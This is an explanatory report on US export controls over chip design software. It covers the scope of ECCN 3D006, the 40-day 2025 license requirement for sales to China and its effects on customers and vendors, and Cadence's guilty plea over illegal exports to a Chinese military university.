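The reach of 3D006 depends on whether paragraph (b)(4) releases tools such as a placement and routing program that handles both FinFET and gate-all-around processes with largely the same code. If it does, 3D006 covers only functions that have no use outside gate-all-around design. One candidate would be an optimizer that chooses the width of the nanosheets in each cell. Wider sheets carry more current and narrower ones save power, but a FinFET has no sheets to adjust. If the paragraph does not release such tools, the entry covers practically every up-to-date product for digital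 layout, and a Chinese designer of 28-nanometer chips needs an export license for software that it will never use on a gate-all-around circuit.

The narrow reading seems to fit the text better, and it matches how the companies wrote about the control. After the Wassenaar decision, a group of semiconductor companies formed an Ad Hoc Working Group on Item 3D6. A month before the control began, the group estimated that the three leading vendors had 5,000 to 10,000 customers worldwide, who might need a license "when and if such 'specially designed' software is identified". So the group was not treating any particular product as clearly covered. But these companies sell or use the tools and stood to gain from a narrow reading.

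The working group, Synopsys and the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics also asked for an exception called TSR, which lets exporters send some controlled software to a wide group of countries if the recipient promises in writing not to pass it on to restricted destinations. BIS had ruled this out in the text of 3D006. The exception would have covered customers in places such as India or Taiwan, but not in China, which is outside the eligible group of countries.

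The working group also wanted BIS to consider software piracy in the destination country when reviewing license applications. Export Compliance Daily reported the group's point that a pirated copy keeps all its essential capabilities, while its user may ignore US export rules. This could be a reason for caution about countries where piracy is common, or a warning that a refused customer may find an illegal copy.

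BIS had said the comments might help it draft future proposals to revise the Wassenaar text, but the wording has mostly stayed the same. BIS did not change 3D006 when it extended its controls on design software in December 2024. At a June 2026 webinar held by the ESD Alliance (2026), the design software industry's trade association, lawyers from Covington still described the entry in the terms of its 2022 heading. Their overview also lists newer entries for software used in advanced packaging and in multipatterning, which prints one dense layer of a chip in several exposures.

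Vendors first classify their own products and can ask BIS for a formal classification if they are unsure. Because the tools come in modules, a vendor can presumably put the functions specific to gate-all-around chips into a separate add-on and keep selling the rest as ordinary 3D991 software, including to Chinese customers designing older chips. The control's coverage therefore depends partly on how a vendor organizes its code.

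### Transistor structure, not nanometers

The 2022 control is a license requirement with no threshold in nanometers, although people sometimes describe it as a ban on design tools for chips of 14 nanometers and below. BIS mentioned 3 nanometers only to explain why the new transistor matters.

The mistake probably comes from mixing up two rules. On October 7, 2022, a week before 3D006 took effect, BIS published its much larger package of controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chip factories in China. That package did use a threshold of 16/14 nanometers for logic chips, and the December 2024 control on the use of design tools adopted the same threshold. The two tests give different results for the same factory's products:

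| Process | Transistor | Tools specially designed for it |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC, 7 nanometers | FinFET | Outside 3D006 |
| TSMC, 3 nanometers | FinFET | Outside 3D006 |
| Samsung, 3 nanometers | Gate-all-around | 3D006, if the other condition holds |
| TSMC, 2 nanometers | Gate-all-around | 3D006, if the other condition holds |

TSMC and Samsung both sell a 3-nanometer process, but only Samsung's uses gate-all-around transistors, so entry 3D006 covers design software for Samsung's process and not for TSMC's. The XRING O1, a 2025 processor from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, is among the most advanced chips that a Chinese company has designed. TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometer process with FinFETs, so 3D006 did not restrict the software needed to design it.

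3D006 covered very little in 2022, but because it is based on transistor structure, its coverage grows without any new rule as the industry adopts gate-all-around transistors. A limit of 14 nanometers, by contrast, covers the same processes every year. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, expected gate-all-around transistors to enter the most advanced designs over the next decade as FinFETs become too hard to shrink. But as the new transistor becomes common, vendors will build support for it into their general tools, and the release paragraphs may then free more of the software than they did at the start.

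On a literal reading, software for designing 3D NAND, the flash memory in phones and solid-state drives, could meet the first condition of 3D006. 3D NAND cells have a gate wrapped around a vertical channel, which BIS classes as a vertical form of gate-all-around architecture. When BIS wrote its 2024 control on manufacturing technology, it added a note to exclude such memory and explained that it had never meant to include it, but the 2022 text of 3D006 has no such note. The second condition would still exclude most 3D NAND design software, because designers don't produce a memory array by synthesizing RTL.

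### Whom the control has affected

3D006 matters to Chinese chip companies when a Chinese designer wants a foreign foundry to make a gate-all-around chip, or when a Chinese foundry tries to develop its own gate-all-around process.

A Chinese company was among the first users of Samsung's gate-all-around process, which entered production at the end of June 2022. In July 2023 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found a chip made with the process in a bitcoin miner from MicroBT, a company in Shenzhen. Mining chips suit a new process because they repeat one small circuit many times, and a few faulty copies do little harm. Engineers finish a chip's layout months before volume production, so the layout of this chip may well have been complete before October 14, 2022. If it wasn't, MicroBT or its design contractor needed an export license or tools outside 3D006.

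US law keeps license applications confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company received a license or never needed one. The August 2022 rule didn't set a special review policy for 3D006, and nothing in its text indicates that BIS would routinely refuse Chinese applicants.

SMIC's advanced logic processes have used FinFETs. In December 2025 TechInsights examined Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and identified SMIC's newest process as a scaled-down version of its 7-nanometer technology. Chinese factories do make gate-all-around devices in very large numbers if 3D NAND is included, which Yangtze Memory Technologies produces in Wuhan. A foundry moving its logic chips to gate-all-around transistors would need the design software well before it had customers, to lay out test chips and develop a library of standard cells. The control can therefore slow a Chinese process at the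 research stage, when few people outside the company would notice.

The vendors lost little revenue at first. Two years after the control took effect, China still provided 16% of Synopsys's revenue. A control that covered most of Synopsys's advanced tools would presumably have reduced its sales in China more.

The ESD Alliance webinar explained that showing controlled source code to a foreign citizen in the US counts as an export unless that person is a permanent resident. A vendor may therefore need a license before it lets a Chinese engineer in California work on the source code of a 3D006 product. The rule on source code doesn't apply to a customer's engineer who only runs the finished program.

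### The 2024 control on manufacturing technology

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added an entry for the manufacturing side of the same technology, ECCN 3E905. It covers the technology required to develop or produce gate-all-around structures. This includes process recipes, which are the conditions and settings for a single manufacturing step, such as the gas, pressure and time a factory uses to etch away the layers between nanosheets without damaging the sheets.

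BIS kept design out of 3E905 with a note that limits the entry to process technology used exclusively for gate-all-around structures at a wafer production facility. The note excludes EDA tools, a chip's GDSII layout and any other technology for producing the layout. The rule also did not revise 3D006, so design software for these chips stayed under that older entry.

PDKs are likewise outside 3E905 unless they contain libraries for chips under 3A001, an entry for especially sensitive electronics. BIS treats a kit as a way to ensure that a design follows the factory's rules, not as instructions that would tell a rival factory how to make the transistors. Under these two entries, a Chinese design team could receive an ordinary gate-all-around PDK without a license and still need one for the software that reads it.

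The license policy for the factory's technology is much stricter than anything in the 2022 rule. Exporters need a license for every country unless an exception applies. BIS presumes approval for a group of close allies and denial for China, and decides case by case for most other countries.

Making a gate-all-around transistor requires lateral etching, which removes material sideways from between the channels, and very precise vertical etching. In the same rule, BIS tightened controls on certain equipment for both by imposing a worldwide license requirement. A Chinese foundry without access to the recipes or the etching machines would have trouble producing these chips even if it had every design tool it wanted.

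Another new entry, 3D907, covers software that aligns electron microscope images of a finished chip's layers and reconstructs the GDSII layout or the netlist. BIS controlled this software to protect American and allied designs from reverse engineering. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked whether the entry also covers software that can recover only part of a layout.

The association had more questions about 3E905. The rule did not define "wafer production facility", and the association wanted BIS to set a minimum number of wafers. It also asked about the general license for foreign employees, which lets citizens of China and certain other countries who already worked for a company on September 6, 2024, keep receiving the technology, including future versions, if the employer reports to BIS every year. BIS's explanation of its related clauses for existing staff referred to people who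 already had access to the technology, but the legal text required only that they already had the job. An engineer who joined in August 2024 and first needed the recipes in October could not tell which condition applied.

### Which allies have matching controls

The software control, 3D006, reached allied countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a different route from the technology control. Other members had agreed to the same text and only had to put it into their own law. The European Union did this through a regulation published on January 11, 2023, five months after the US rule, according to the European Commission's *2022 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2023). A Siemens office in Germany therefore has to check both EU and US rules before it sends such software to China. Canada's control list includes Wassenaar controls up to December 2023, according to Global Affairs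 Canada, and its dual-use controls generally apply to every destination except the United States.

Governments can still apply the same wording differently. In its comments to BIS, STMicroelectronics pointed out that the EU has no standard definition of "specially designed" and leaves the interpretation to national authorities. A module that the American definition excludes from control might need a license from one European government but not another.

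The US adopted the 2024 technology control without a Wassenaar decision. Agreement there had become far harder after Russia, which can block any proposal, invaded Ukraine in February 2022, so the US coordinated with a smaller set of countries. As an incentive, it offered an exception called Implemented Export Controls. Once a country adopts an equivalent control on an item, American companies can export that item to it without an individual license.

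The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) lists the countries that had qualified for the exception for gate-all-around technology by December 2, 2024. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom qualified from the first day. Denmark, Finland and Japan followed on September 17, Norway on November 1, and the Netherlands and Slovenia on December 2.

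South Korea and Taiwan, the home countries of Samsung and TSMC, were not on that list. BIS had covered their existing projects with a separate general license, which allows exports to certain partner countries for development or production that began by September 6, 2024. Exporters would need their own licenses for newer work. The chip association asked BIS to exempt transfers within companies based in the US or those partner countries, regardless of when the work began. It argued that the licenses added paperwork without making diversion to China less likely.

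## What happened when design software sales to China needed export licenses in 2025?

On Friday, May 23, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Cadence and Siemens by letter that they needed an export license to sell ordinary chip design software to anyone in China. Until then, they had needed one only for gate-all-around tools and for particular customers and uses. The new requirement, which lasted 40 days, also covered software for the cheapest chips and sales to customers with no military connection.

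### The letters

BIS did not publish the letters, so outsiders know their terms only from the companies. Kirkland's *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach*, a law firm's client alert, describes the terms based on a public filing by Cadence. Cadence needed an export license for software classified under 3D991 and technology under 3E991 if any party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere in the world. BIS cited an unacceptable risk that the products would end up in military use.

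The first condition depended on location rather than nationality, so it covered an American chip company's design center in Shanghai. It apparently did not cover a Chinese company's office in Singapore, as long as nobody in China took part in the deal and the company had no military role.

BIS normally uses "is informed" letters to name particular organizations that a vendor may not supply without an export license. Kirkland calls it novel to treat a whole country as the risk, although BIS had done something similar in April 2025, when it restricted Nvidia's sales of its H20 AI chip to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. A vendor without a letter could have kept selling, but BIS also wrote to smaller makers of design software, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times.

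Siemens received its letter late on the Friday before the US Memorial Day holiday, when few people were at work to interpret it. Schnitger Corp questions why the matter could not have waited until Tuesday in *Siemens’ update on US China EDA ban* (2025), a consultant's account of conversations with Siemens staff.

Synopsys received its letter on May 29, six days after the other two. On May 28, Synopsys (2025) had forecast revenue of at least $1,755 million for the quarter ending in July. News of the restrictions broke the same day, and chief executive Sassine Ghazi denied having received a letter, according to Wccftech's *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software Restrictions On China*. After the letter arrived, Synopsys (2025) suspended its forecasts for the quarter and the year. Cadence kept its forecasts, though it called the new requirements complex and asked BIS to clarify them,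 according to Schnitger Corp's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025).

### What stopped and what kept running

Under the letters, a vendor could still apply for a license to export the covered products, but all three vendors stopped selling them in the meantime.

Tony Hemmelgarn, who runs Siemens's industrial software business, confirmed on June 4 that the company had restricted access to everything under the two classifications (Hemmelgarn, 2025, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*). Another executive, Brenda Discher, told Schnitger Corp that Siemens had stopped delivering, licensing, supporting and patching the covered products. It continued to sell some of its circuit board tools in China. Its EDA staff there worked in sales and support, not development, so the letter stopped much of their work.

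Synopsys at first went further, telling its staff in China on May 30 to halt sales and services and take no new orders, according to an internal letter seen by Reuters and reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025). The halt also covered global customers' employees at sites in China. Synopsys disabled Chinese customers' access to its support portal, SolvNetPlus, as well. The company said it based these steps on its initial interpretation of the restrictions.

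Customers noticed within days. By May 29, an employee of a Chinese chip design company could no longer download Cadence software or Siemens's Calibre but could still download from Synopsys, according to Caixin Global's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025). That fits the dates of the letters, since Synopsys received its letter only that day.

Tools that customers had already installed kept working. Kirkland advised that the letters did not affect copies on customers' own computers in China but did prohibit updates, patches and other services.

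Suppose a team in Shanghai was laying out a 28-nanometer chip for a washing machine in mid-June. Its routing tool still ran, but if the tool crashed on one block of the design, the team could not report the fault to the vendor or download a fix. If the foundry revised its design rules and the new rule file required a newer version of Calibre, the team could not get that version and might have had to delay its tapeout. Most teams could presumably work around such problems for a few weeks.

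An expired license key was more serious, because the letters also required an export license for every new key to a 3D991 tool in China.

### The partial restart and the withdrawal

By June 12, Synopsys had resumed some sales to existing customers, according to a Reuters report cited in Wang's *China delays Synopsys–Ansys deal amid heightened US tech export curbs*. These customers could again buy design IP and two kinds of verification hardware, ZeBu emulators and HAPS prototyping systems. Synopsys also reopened part of its support portal, but not the documents on its core design tools. Those tools remained unavailable, and Synopsys could not take on new customers, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025).

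BIS has classified EDA hardware under 3B991, but the letters, as Cadence described them, named only 3D991 and 3E991. Synopsys had probably stopped more sales than it needed to, and resumed selling hardware once its lawyers had read the terms closely. Its resumption of design IP sales is harder to explain, because BIS put Cadence's design IP under 3E991. Perhaps some of Synopsys's blocks have a different classification, or BIS gave the company guidance that it did not publish.

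BIS withdrew the restrictions on July 2, effective immediately, according to Synopsys (2025). They had applied to Synopsys for 34 days. On July 3, Hemmelgarn announced that Siemens had restored full access to the software and resumed sales and support. Synopsys and Cadence were still restoring their customers' access.

### How many customers would have lost their tools?

The damage the 40-day halt could do depended mainly on how many keys expired during it. If every key lasts *T* days and the expiry dates are spread evenly, a share *D/T* of them expires during a halt of *D* days. That share is 40/365, or about 11%, for yearly keys and 40/1,095, or about 4%, for three-year contracts.

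Customers in that 11% would have lost anywhere from almost nothing to the full 40 days, with longer losses for those whose keys expired earlier in the period. Their average loss would have been 20 days. Averaged over all customers, including those whose keys stayed valid, the loss is *D²/2T*, or 2.2 days for yearly keys.

| | 40 days | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly keys that expire | 11% | 100% |
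| Three-year contracts that end | 4% | 33% |
| Average tool time lost per customer, yearly keys | 2.2 days | 183 days |
| Average tool time lost per customer, three-year contracts | 0.7 days | 61 days |

The tool time lost rises with the square of the halt's length, as long as the halt is shorter than the term of the key. A year-long halt would have been about nine times as long as a 40-day one, but customers would have lost over 80 times as much tool time. After a year, all customers with yearly keys would have lost their tools, as would a third of those whose keys covered a full three-year contract.

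The row that applies depends on how vendors issue the keys, and accounts of this differ. Trey Campbell, Synopsys's head of investor relations, told DIGITIMES in June that contracts typically ran for 2.5 to 3.5 years and that customers would "go dark at some point", depending on their renewal dates. At those lengths, between 3% and 4.4% of contracts would have ended within 40 days. TrendForce, drawing on the Chinese technology site Mydrivers, describes similar contracts but adds that Synopsys issues a new key each year within them. It concludes that Chinese customers could use the tools at least until their contracts ended. That would be true only if Synopsys could still send the yearly keys, which would have required an export license under the terms of the letters. The yearly figure therefore probably better reflects the legal effect of the letters, though the contract figure is probably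 more accurate for customers who already held keys for the whole term.

Even spacing is a simplification. Software companies tend to close many deals at the end of a quarter, and June 30 fell within the 40 days, so the true share may have been higher. It may also have been lower, because customers who feared new controls could have renewed early, in the spring. The calculation also assumes that BIS granted no export licenses during the 40 days and that nobody bypassed the keys.

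It is also based on one key per customer. A design team usually holds several, and losing the timing analyzer can hold up a project even if the router still runs. If a team had three yearly keys with unrelated expiry dates, the chance that at least one would expire in 40 days was 1 − (1 − 0.11)³, or nearly 30%. So some companies were probably in real difficulty by late June, even though Campbell described the immediate effect on customers as limited.

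The key calculations omit some effects that a year-long halt would have had. Schnitger Corp expected a long stalemate to encourage piracy and force Siemens and the others to lay off their staff in China, who would then probably find work with Chinese competitors.

### What the vendors lost

Cadence reports China's share of its revenue every quarter. Each estimate below is that share, as given in *14% Revenue Growth and ~45% Non-GAAP Operating Margin for 2025*, multiplied by the company's total revenue. Cadence rounds the shares to whole percentages, so each estimate could be off by about $7 million.

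| Quarter | China's share, 2025 | Revenue from China, 2025 | Revenue from China, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 11% | $137 million | $121 million |
| April–June | 9% | $115 million | $127 million |
| July–September | 18% | $241 million | $158 million |
| October–December | 12% | $173 million | $176 million |

The restrictions were in force for about 40% of the second quarter. If China had kept its 11% share of Cadence's revenue, the company would have earned about $25 million more there. Its Chinese revenue fell 6% from a year earlier, according to TradingView's *CADENCE DESIGN SYSTEMS INC SEC 10-Q Report*, while its total revenue grew 20%.

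Cadence could easily afford the halt. In Cadence's *Exceeded Q2 Guidance for Revenue & Non-GAAP EPS* (2025), finance chief John Wall reported that growth elsewhere had more than offset the restrictions, and the company raised the midpoint of its 2025 revenue forecast by $50 million. The same quarter's results included a charge related to the $140.6 million that Cadence agreed to pay over its earlier illegal exports to China, an amount several times the revenue it lost to the halt.

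In the third quarter, Cadence gained much more Chinese revenue than it had lost in the second. Chinese revenue was about $80 million higher than it would have been at a 12% share, China's average for 2024. Part of this was presumably delayed business. On the July earnings call, reproduced in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), a Deutsche Bank analyst remarked that Cadence had been unable to recognize a month of Chinese revenue, and some of that would have moved into the next quarter. But the shortfall was only about $25 million, so most of the extra revenue must have another explanation. Chinese customers may have bought early in case the restrictions returned, and they may also have had more chips to design. According to MarketBeat, Cadence described Chinese design activity as very strong and its customers' behavior as "back to normal".

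Cadence's full-year revenue from China grew between 14% and 24%, depending on rounding. Before the restrictions, the company had expected no growth there.

Synopsys had a much worse year in China, only partly because of the letters. Its Chinese revenue had already dropped by 28% in the quarter that ended on April 30, a month before its letter. Wang reports this figure as part of the cost of decoupling, and Campbell told DIGITIMES that new regulations had halted work on many AI and high-performance computing chips, which left design IP unused. If the halted work accounts for the drop, the cause was probably an earlier rule, such as the January 2025 rule on foundries.

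Synopsys also had weak results for the quarter that included the halt. *Synopsys' IP business underperforms in 3QFY25, announces 10% workforce reduction* (Chang and Chen) reports revenue of $1.74 billion, including $78 million from the newly acquired Ansys. Without Ansys, revenue was about $1.66 billion, roughly $90 million below the low end of the May 28 forecast. The company's shares fell by nearly 35% the day after it published the results in September, Bajwa (2025) reported for Reuters.

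The disappointing result was concentrated in design IP. Revenue from that business fell by 8% to $428 million, about $120 million below what analysts expected, according to Futurum's *Synopsys Q3 FY 2025*. Ghazi gave three reasons for the result. Although the restrictions had lasted only six weeks, they had made Chinese customers hesitate over long-term commitments. A major foundry customer, probably Intel, had not brought the expected business. Synopsys had also assigned engineers to the wrong projects.

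Synopsys's weakness was in design IP, which it could sell again by mid-June. Its core design tools stayed blocked until July, yet the segment that contains them grew by about 16% even without Ansys. This suggests that the legal halt itself did not cause the weakness. Customers' hesitation could explain the pattern, because a company that licenses a memory interface commits itself to a supplier for the life of a chip. The other two reasons could also explain it, and an executive whose company has made mistakes has some incentive to list a government's decision first. Cadence's strong third quarter also counts against a general loss of confidence in American suppliers.

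Analysts had expected Synopsys's revenue from China to fall by 16% to $830 million in the fiscal year that ended in October 2025, according to Visible Alpha's *Synopsys to see China revenue drop 16% YOY amid US export curbs*. It was actually $814 million including Ansys and about $770 million excluding it. Ghazi warned that the problems in China could continue into fiscal 2026. The company's overall profit still recovered. Synopsys (2026) reported net income of $545.8 million for the quarter to July 2026, more than twice that of the same quarter in 2025.

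Siemens publishes no separate EDA revenue for China, so the effect on it is not visible from outside.

### Chinese suppliers' shares and orders

Shares in Chinese makers of design software rose immediately. On May 29, Primarius and Semitronix both rose 20%, the daily limit for their sections of the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, and Empyrean, the best known of the three, rose 14.7%, according to *Chinese Chip Design Software Stocks Jump* (Liao, 2025). The next day, Primarius rose another 4.3%, while Semitronix fell 3.2% and Empyrean fell 4.6%. Over the two days, Primarius gained about 25%, Semitronix 16% and Empyrean 9%.

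Investors expected the restrictions to last, or customers to look for Chinese tools even if they were lifted. But changing layout tools takes so much work that few teams would have moved a live project during a 40-day interruption. A company could more easily have bought a Chinese tool as a reserve and tried it on its next chip. Cadence's third-quarter revenue suggests that any such purchases replaced little spending on American tools.

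### Military risk or bargaining over rare earths?

The official reason for the letters was the risk of military use, and there is some evidence for that risk. On July 28, 2025, less than four weeks after the withdrawal, BIS announced a $95 million penalty against Cadence. According to BIS, Cadence's Chinese employees had knowingly supplied organizations that develop supercomputers for China's military and nuclear weapons programs. Vendors also have difficulty knowing where a chip ends up, since the same chip may go into both household appliances and weapons.

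But those sales by Cadence were already illegal, because the customers were on the Entity List or closely connected with organizations on it. A countrywide license requirement would have helped mainly by letting BIS examine sales to customers no one yet suspected. It would also have put every maker of chips for toys and coffee machines through the same procedure. Discher made a similar objection, noting that Siemens's tools had contributed to the chips in "your coffee pot".

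The other reading is that the US wanted leverage over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, aircraft and weapons. China dominates the processing of these metals and began requiring export licenses for several of them in April 2025. In Geneva in May, the two governments agreed to suspend most of their new tariffs, and the US also expected China to ease the supply of rare earths. When Chinese approvals remained slow, Washington considered this a breach of the spirit of the agreement. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025), a note from a research firm that follows Chinese policy, describes the restrictions on design software as a response to those delays. It argues that keeping the restrictions would have been disproportionately disruptive, and that they looked more like a negotiating tactic.

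The way the restrictions ended supports this reading. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, spoke by phone on June 5, and negotiators met in London a few days later, but the letters remained in force. On June 27, China's Ministry of Commerce announced the outline of an agreement under which China would review and approve export applications for controlled items and the US would cancel a series of restrictions, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025). BIS withdrew the letters five days later, although nothing had happened in the meantime to make Chinese military use of the tools less likely.

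Design software was also only one item in a wider package. In the same days in May, the US told a broad range of companies to stop shipping goods to China without an export license and revoked some licenses it had already granted. The affected products included chemicals for chip factories. The items have little in common as military risks, but China buys all of them from the US and would find them hard to replace quickly.

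Leverage and military risk could both have been motives. Officials who want leverage can choose products that have worried them for years, and the law requires them to cite national security or foreign policy as a reason. But if military risk had been the main reason, BIS would probably have replaced the letters with something narrower, such as a list of suspect customers, rather than returning to the earlier rules. Leverage therefore explains the timing of both the letters and their withdrawal much better.

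China could also put pressure on the EDA industry. Synopsys needed the Chinese antitrust regulator to approve its $35 billion purchase of Ansys, which the US and the European Union had already approved. The regulator delayed its decision after the US sent the letters, according to a Financial Times report that Wang cites. Ansys earned only about 5% of its revenue in China, but that was enough for Beijing to hold up a purchase worth several times what all of China's foreign EDA suppliers sell in a year. Synopsys completed the deal in July, after the US had withdrawn the letters.

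Shares of the American vendors Synopsys and Cadence each rose by as much as 6% on July 3, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025).

### The threat to "critical software"

On October 9, 2025, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, including some on products made abroad with Chinese materials. Trump responded the next day with a second threat, writing on his social network, Truth Social, that from November 1 the US would impose export controls on "any and all critical software" and an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

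Trump did not define "critical software." The term could have included operating systems, databases and aircraft design software. Chip design tools were an obvious candidate, since BIS had restricted them a few months earlier and could have sent similar letters again.

The October threat gave customers three weeks' notice, enough to download the latest versions, request patches and perhaps renew a contract early, whereas the May measure forced vendors to stop before most customers knew that anything had changed. Cadence's figures show little sign of a rush, since its Chinese revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was about the same as a year earlier.

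The controls never took effect. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30. China agreed to suspend its October controls for a year, while the US dropped the additional tariff and suspended the Affiliates Rule. The suspension of that rule was the most concrete result for EDA vendors, because it spared them from treating many Chinese subsidiaries as listed customers.

It is less clear whether design software came up at the 2026 US-China summits, but the November 2026 chip rule did not restore the country-wide license requirement for ordinary design tools.

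Cadence was cautious about China in its forecast for early 2026, according to Futurum's *Cadence Q4 FY 2025 Earnings Underscore AI-Led EDA Momentum*. In August 2026, Synopsys still assumed in its forecasts that export controls would not change further. It had made the same assumption in its forecast of May 28, 2025, the day before the letter arrived.

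## Can export controls on software be enforced?

A vendor can send a design tool to China over the internet in minutes, without it passing through customs. Enforcement therefore depends mainly on the vendor, which has to identify its customers and withhold software, keys and support when the rules require it. The best evidence of how this works comes from the vendor Cadence, which agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiracy in connection with five years of illegal exports to a Chinese military university.

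### A university under another name

China's National University of Defense Technology answers to the commission that commands the country's armed forces. The US put the university on the Entity List on February 18, 2015, because it had used American chips in its Tianhe supercomputers, which US officials believed helped simulate nuclear explosions. After that, Cadence needed licenses to export to the university, but it never obtained them.

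Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university through an account called Central South CAD Center, or CSCC. The account dated from 2002, so nobody had invented the name to evade the listing. Cadence's database recorded CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road in Changsha, according to the *Information*, the Department of Justice's criminal charging document. No such address exists, but 54 Deya Road is on the university's campus.

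The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists 56 illegal transactions between September 2015 and September 2020, worth $45.3 million in total.

| What Cadence supplied | Transactions | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, sold | 10 | $22.0 million | 48% |
| Design IP | 7 | $10.8 million | 24% |
| Hardware, loaned | 22 | $9.9 million | 22% |
| Software | 17 | $2.6 million | 6% |

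(A press release, the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, gives at least 59 exports, but the court filings also list 56.)

Software made up only a small part of the case by value. About 70% was hardware, apparently mostly emulators, which somebody had to ship to Changsha and install. This gave Cadence many more chances to notice its customer's identity than downloads alone would have. Value is a poor measure of the software's importance, since an emulator costs far more than many of the programs a designer can't work without. The smallest software export on BIS's list cost $3,443.

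Sales also grew after the listing. BIS's figures add up to $1.5 million for 2015, $7.3 million for 2018 and $18.5 million for 2020, although the 2020 sales ended on September 1.

### How Cadence missed the connection

On February 18, 2015, the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed employees, including some in China, that sales to the university would require export licenses. But the people who knew who CSCC was mostly did not tell the people responsible for compliance, and some actively hid it.

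In May 2015, Cadence's head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016, a salesperson assured a professor at the university that future projects could continue under CSCC's name or any other, according to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025). In October 2019, a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly email about Chinese customers and resend it without its reference to the People's Liberation Army.

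Other employees saw the evidence during their ordinary work. When staff invited CSCC's engineers to training courses abroad, they addressed the letters to the university's School of Computer. Technicians installed machines on the campus, which one of them described as a "military based campus". Another explained that the site had no email or internet access because of strict military rules. In 2017, the vice president for the Asia-Pacific region wrote to a more senior executive that CSCC designed chips for the Tianhe supercomputer. The executive replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs. Let's sign them up."

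The finance department also came close to discovering the truth about CSCC. When CSCC paid late, a credit manager found no information about it in English, a colleague found none in Chinese, and the usual credit databases did not list it. The finance staff treated this as a credit problem, and a vice president suggested relying on CSCC's payment history. Cadence exported another $15.6 million of products to CSCC after that exchange in April 2020.

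Through 2019, Cadence had one export control officer for the whole company, while its sales staff earned commissions. Commissions that may have come from CSCC made up almost half of the account salesperson's total pay in 2020, but less than 1.5% of the pay of three more senior colleagues. The wish to keep a large customer therefore explains the managers' conduct better than personal gain does.

In January 2019, Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved. Such letters are of little use against a customer that is hiding its identity, because it can sign a false one.

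### How Cadence found it

In 2020, BIS widened its rule on military users in China, and Cadence's compliance staff reviewed their Chinese customers in response. They found no public record that CSCC existed, but Cadence's own files listed contacts with university email addresses and hardware installed on the campus. Cadence ended the relationship on September 10, 2020.

A compliance department with more people and access to the sales records could have reached the review's conclusion in 2015 without secret intelligence, which suggests that much of the failure was avoidable. Since 2020 Cadence has hired more compliance staff and now screens its customers and databases more thoroughly.

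The Entity List was of limited help. BIS warned Cadence about CSCC in an "is informed" letter in November 2021 but did not add the name to the list until June 2022, more than seven years after it had listed the university. Until then, a vendor that only checked its customers' names against the list would have found no match for CSCC.

### The transfer to Phytium

After ending its business with CSCC, Cadence made a second mistake, this time involving Phytium, a Chinese fabless company that designs processors for the Tianhe supercomputers. BIS cites a newspaper report that Phytium used American tools to design chips for a military supercomputer that models hypersonic flight. Phytium was not yet on the Entity List in the autumn of 2020.

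CSCC's head complained to a Cadence executive in October about the lost supplies, and wrote that CSCC was effectively Phytium. Cadence then agreed to let CSCC assign its contracts to Phytium, which paid nothing for them. Cadence confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal entity, obtained corporate addresses away from the university, and had Phytium certify that its products would not support military items. But two months later, for a routine inventory audit, a salesperson named the same professor at the university as the contact for both customers.

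Phytium was unlisted, but the transfer was still illegal because the products had already been exported illegally. The regulations forbid anyone who knows of an illegal export, or has reason to know of it, from transferring the product.

Between November 2020 and February 2021, Cadence transferred the software and the design IP but none of the hardware. An engineering director described the IP transfer as largely a matter of moving contacts from one customer to the other in Cadence's database. Moving nine machines to a new laboratory would have tied up so many technicians that an employee warned of delays for other customers. Cadence stopped all business with Phytium on March 31, 2021, a few weeks after BIS subpoenaed its records and eight days before BIS added Phytium to the Entity List.

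### The penalties and what followed

Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy to violate export controls. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), this was the first corporate guilty plea that the Justice Department and BIS had coordinated since the department revised its enforcement policy in March 2024.

The criminal part came to $117.8 million, including a $72.5 million fine and forfeiture of the full $45.3 million. BIS imposed another $95.3 million. Each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, which reduced the total from $213.1 million to $140.6 million.

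The net amount is 3.1 times the value of the illegal exports. If a vendor paid 3.1 times its revenue from such sales when caught and nothing otherwise, the sales would lose money on average once the chance of being caught exceeded about one in three. The true threshold is probably lower, because the vendor also has production costs and legal bills. The chance of being caught is unknown, since undetected sales leave no public record.

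Cadence expected a new US tax law to save it about $140 million in cash taxes, roughly the amount of its penalty for China sales, according to eeNews Europe's *Cadence fined 140m for China EDA sales*. The saving made the penalty easier to pay but did not reduce the punishment, because Cadence would have saved the money anyway.

Cadence paid the fine in the third quarter of 2025, according to its annual report, *FY 2025 Form 10-K*. The plea agreement made the fine due at sentencing, so the court had presumably accepted the plea by the end of September. However, the Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), last updated on September 12, mentions only the agreement.

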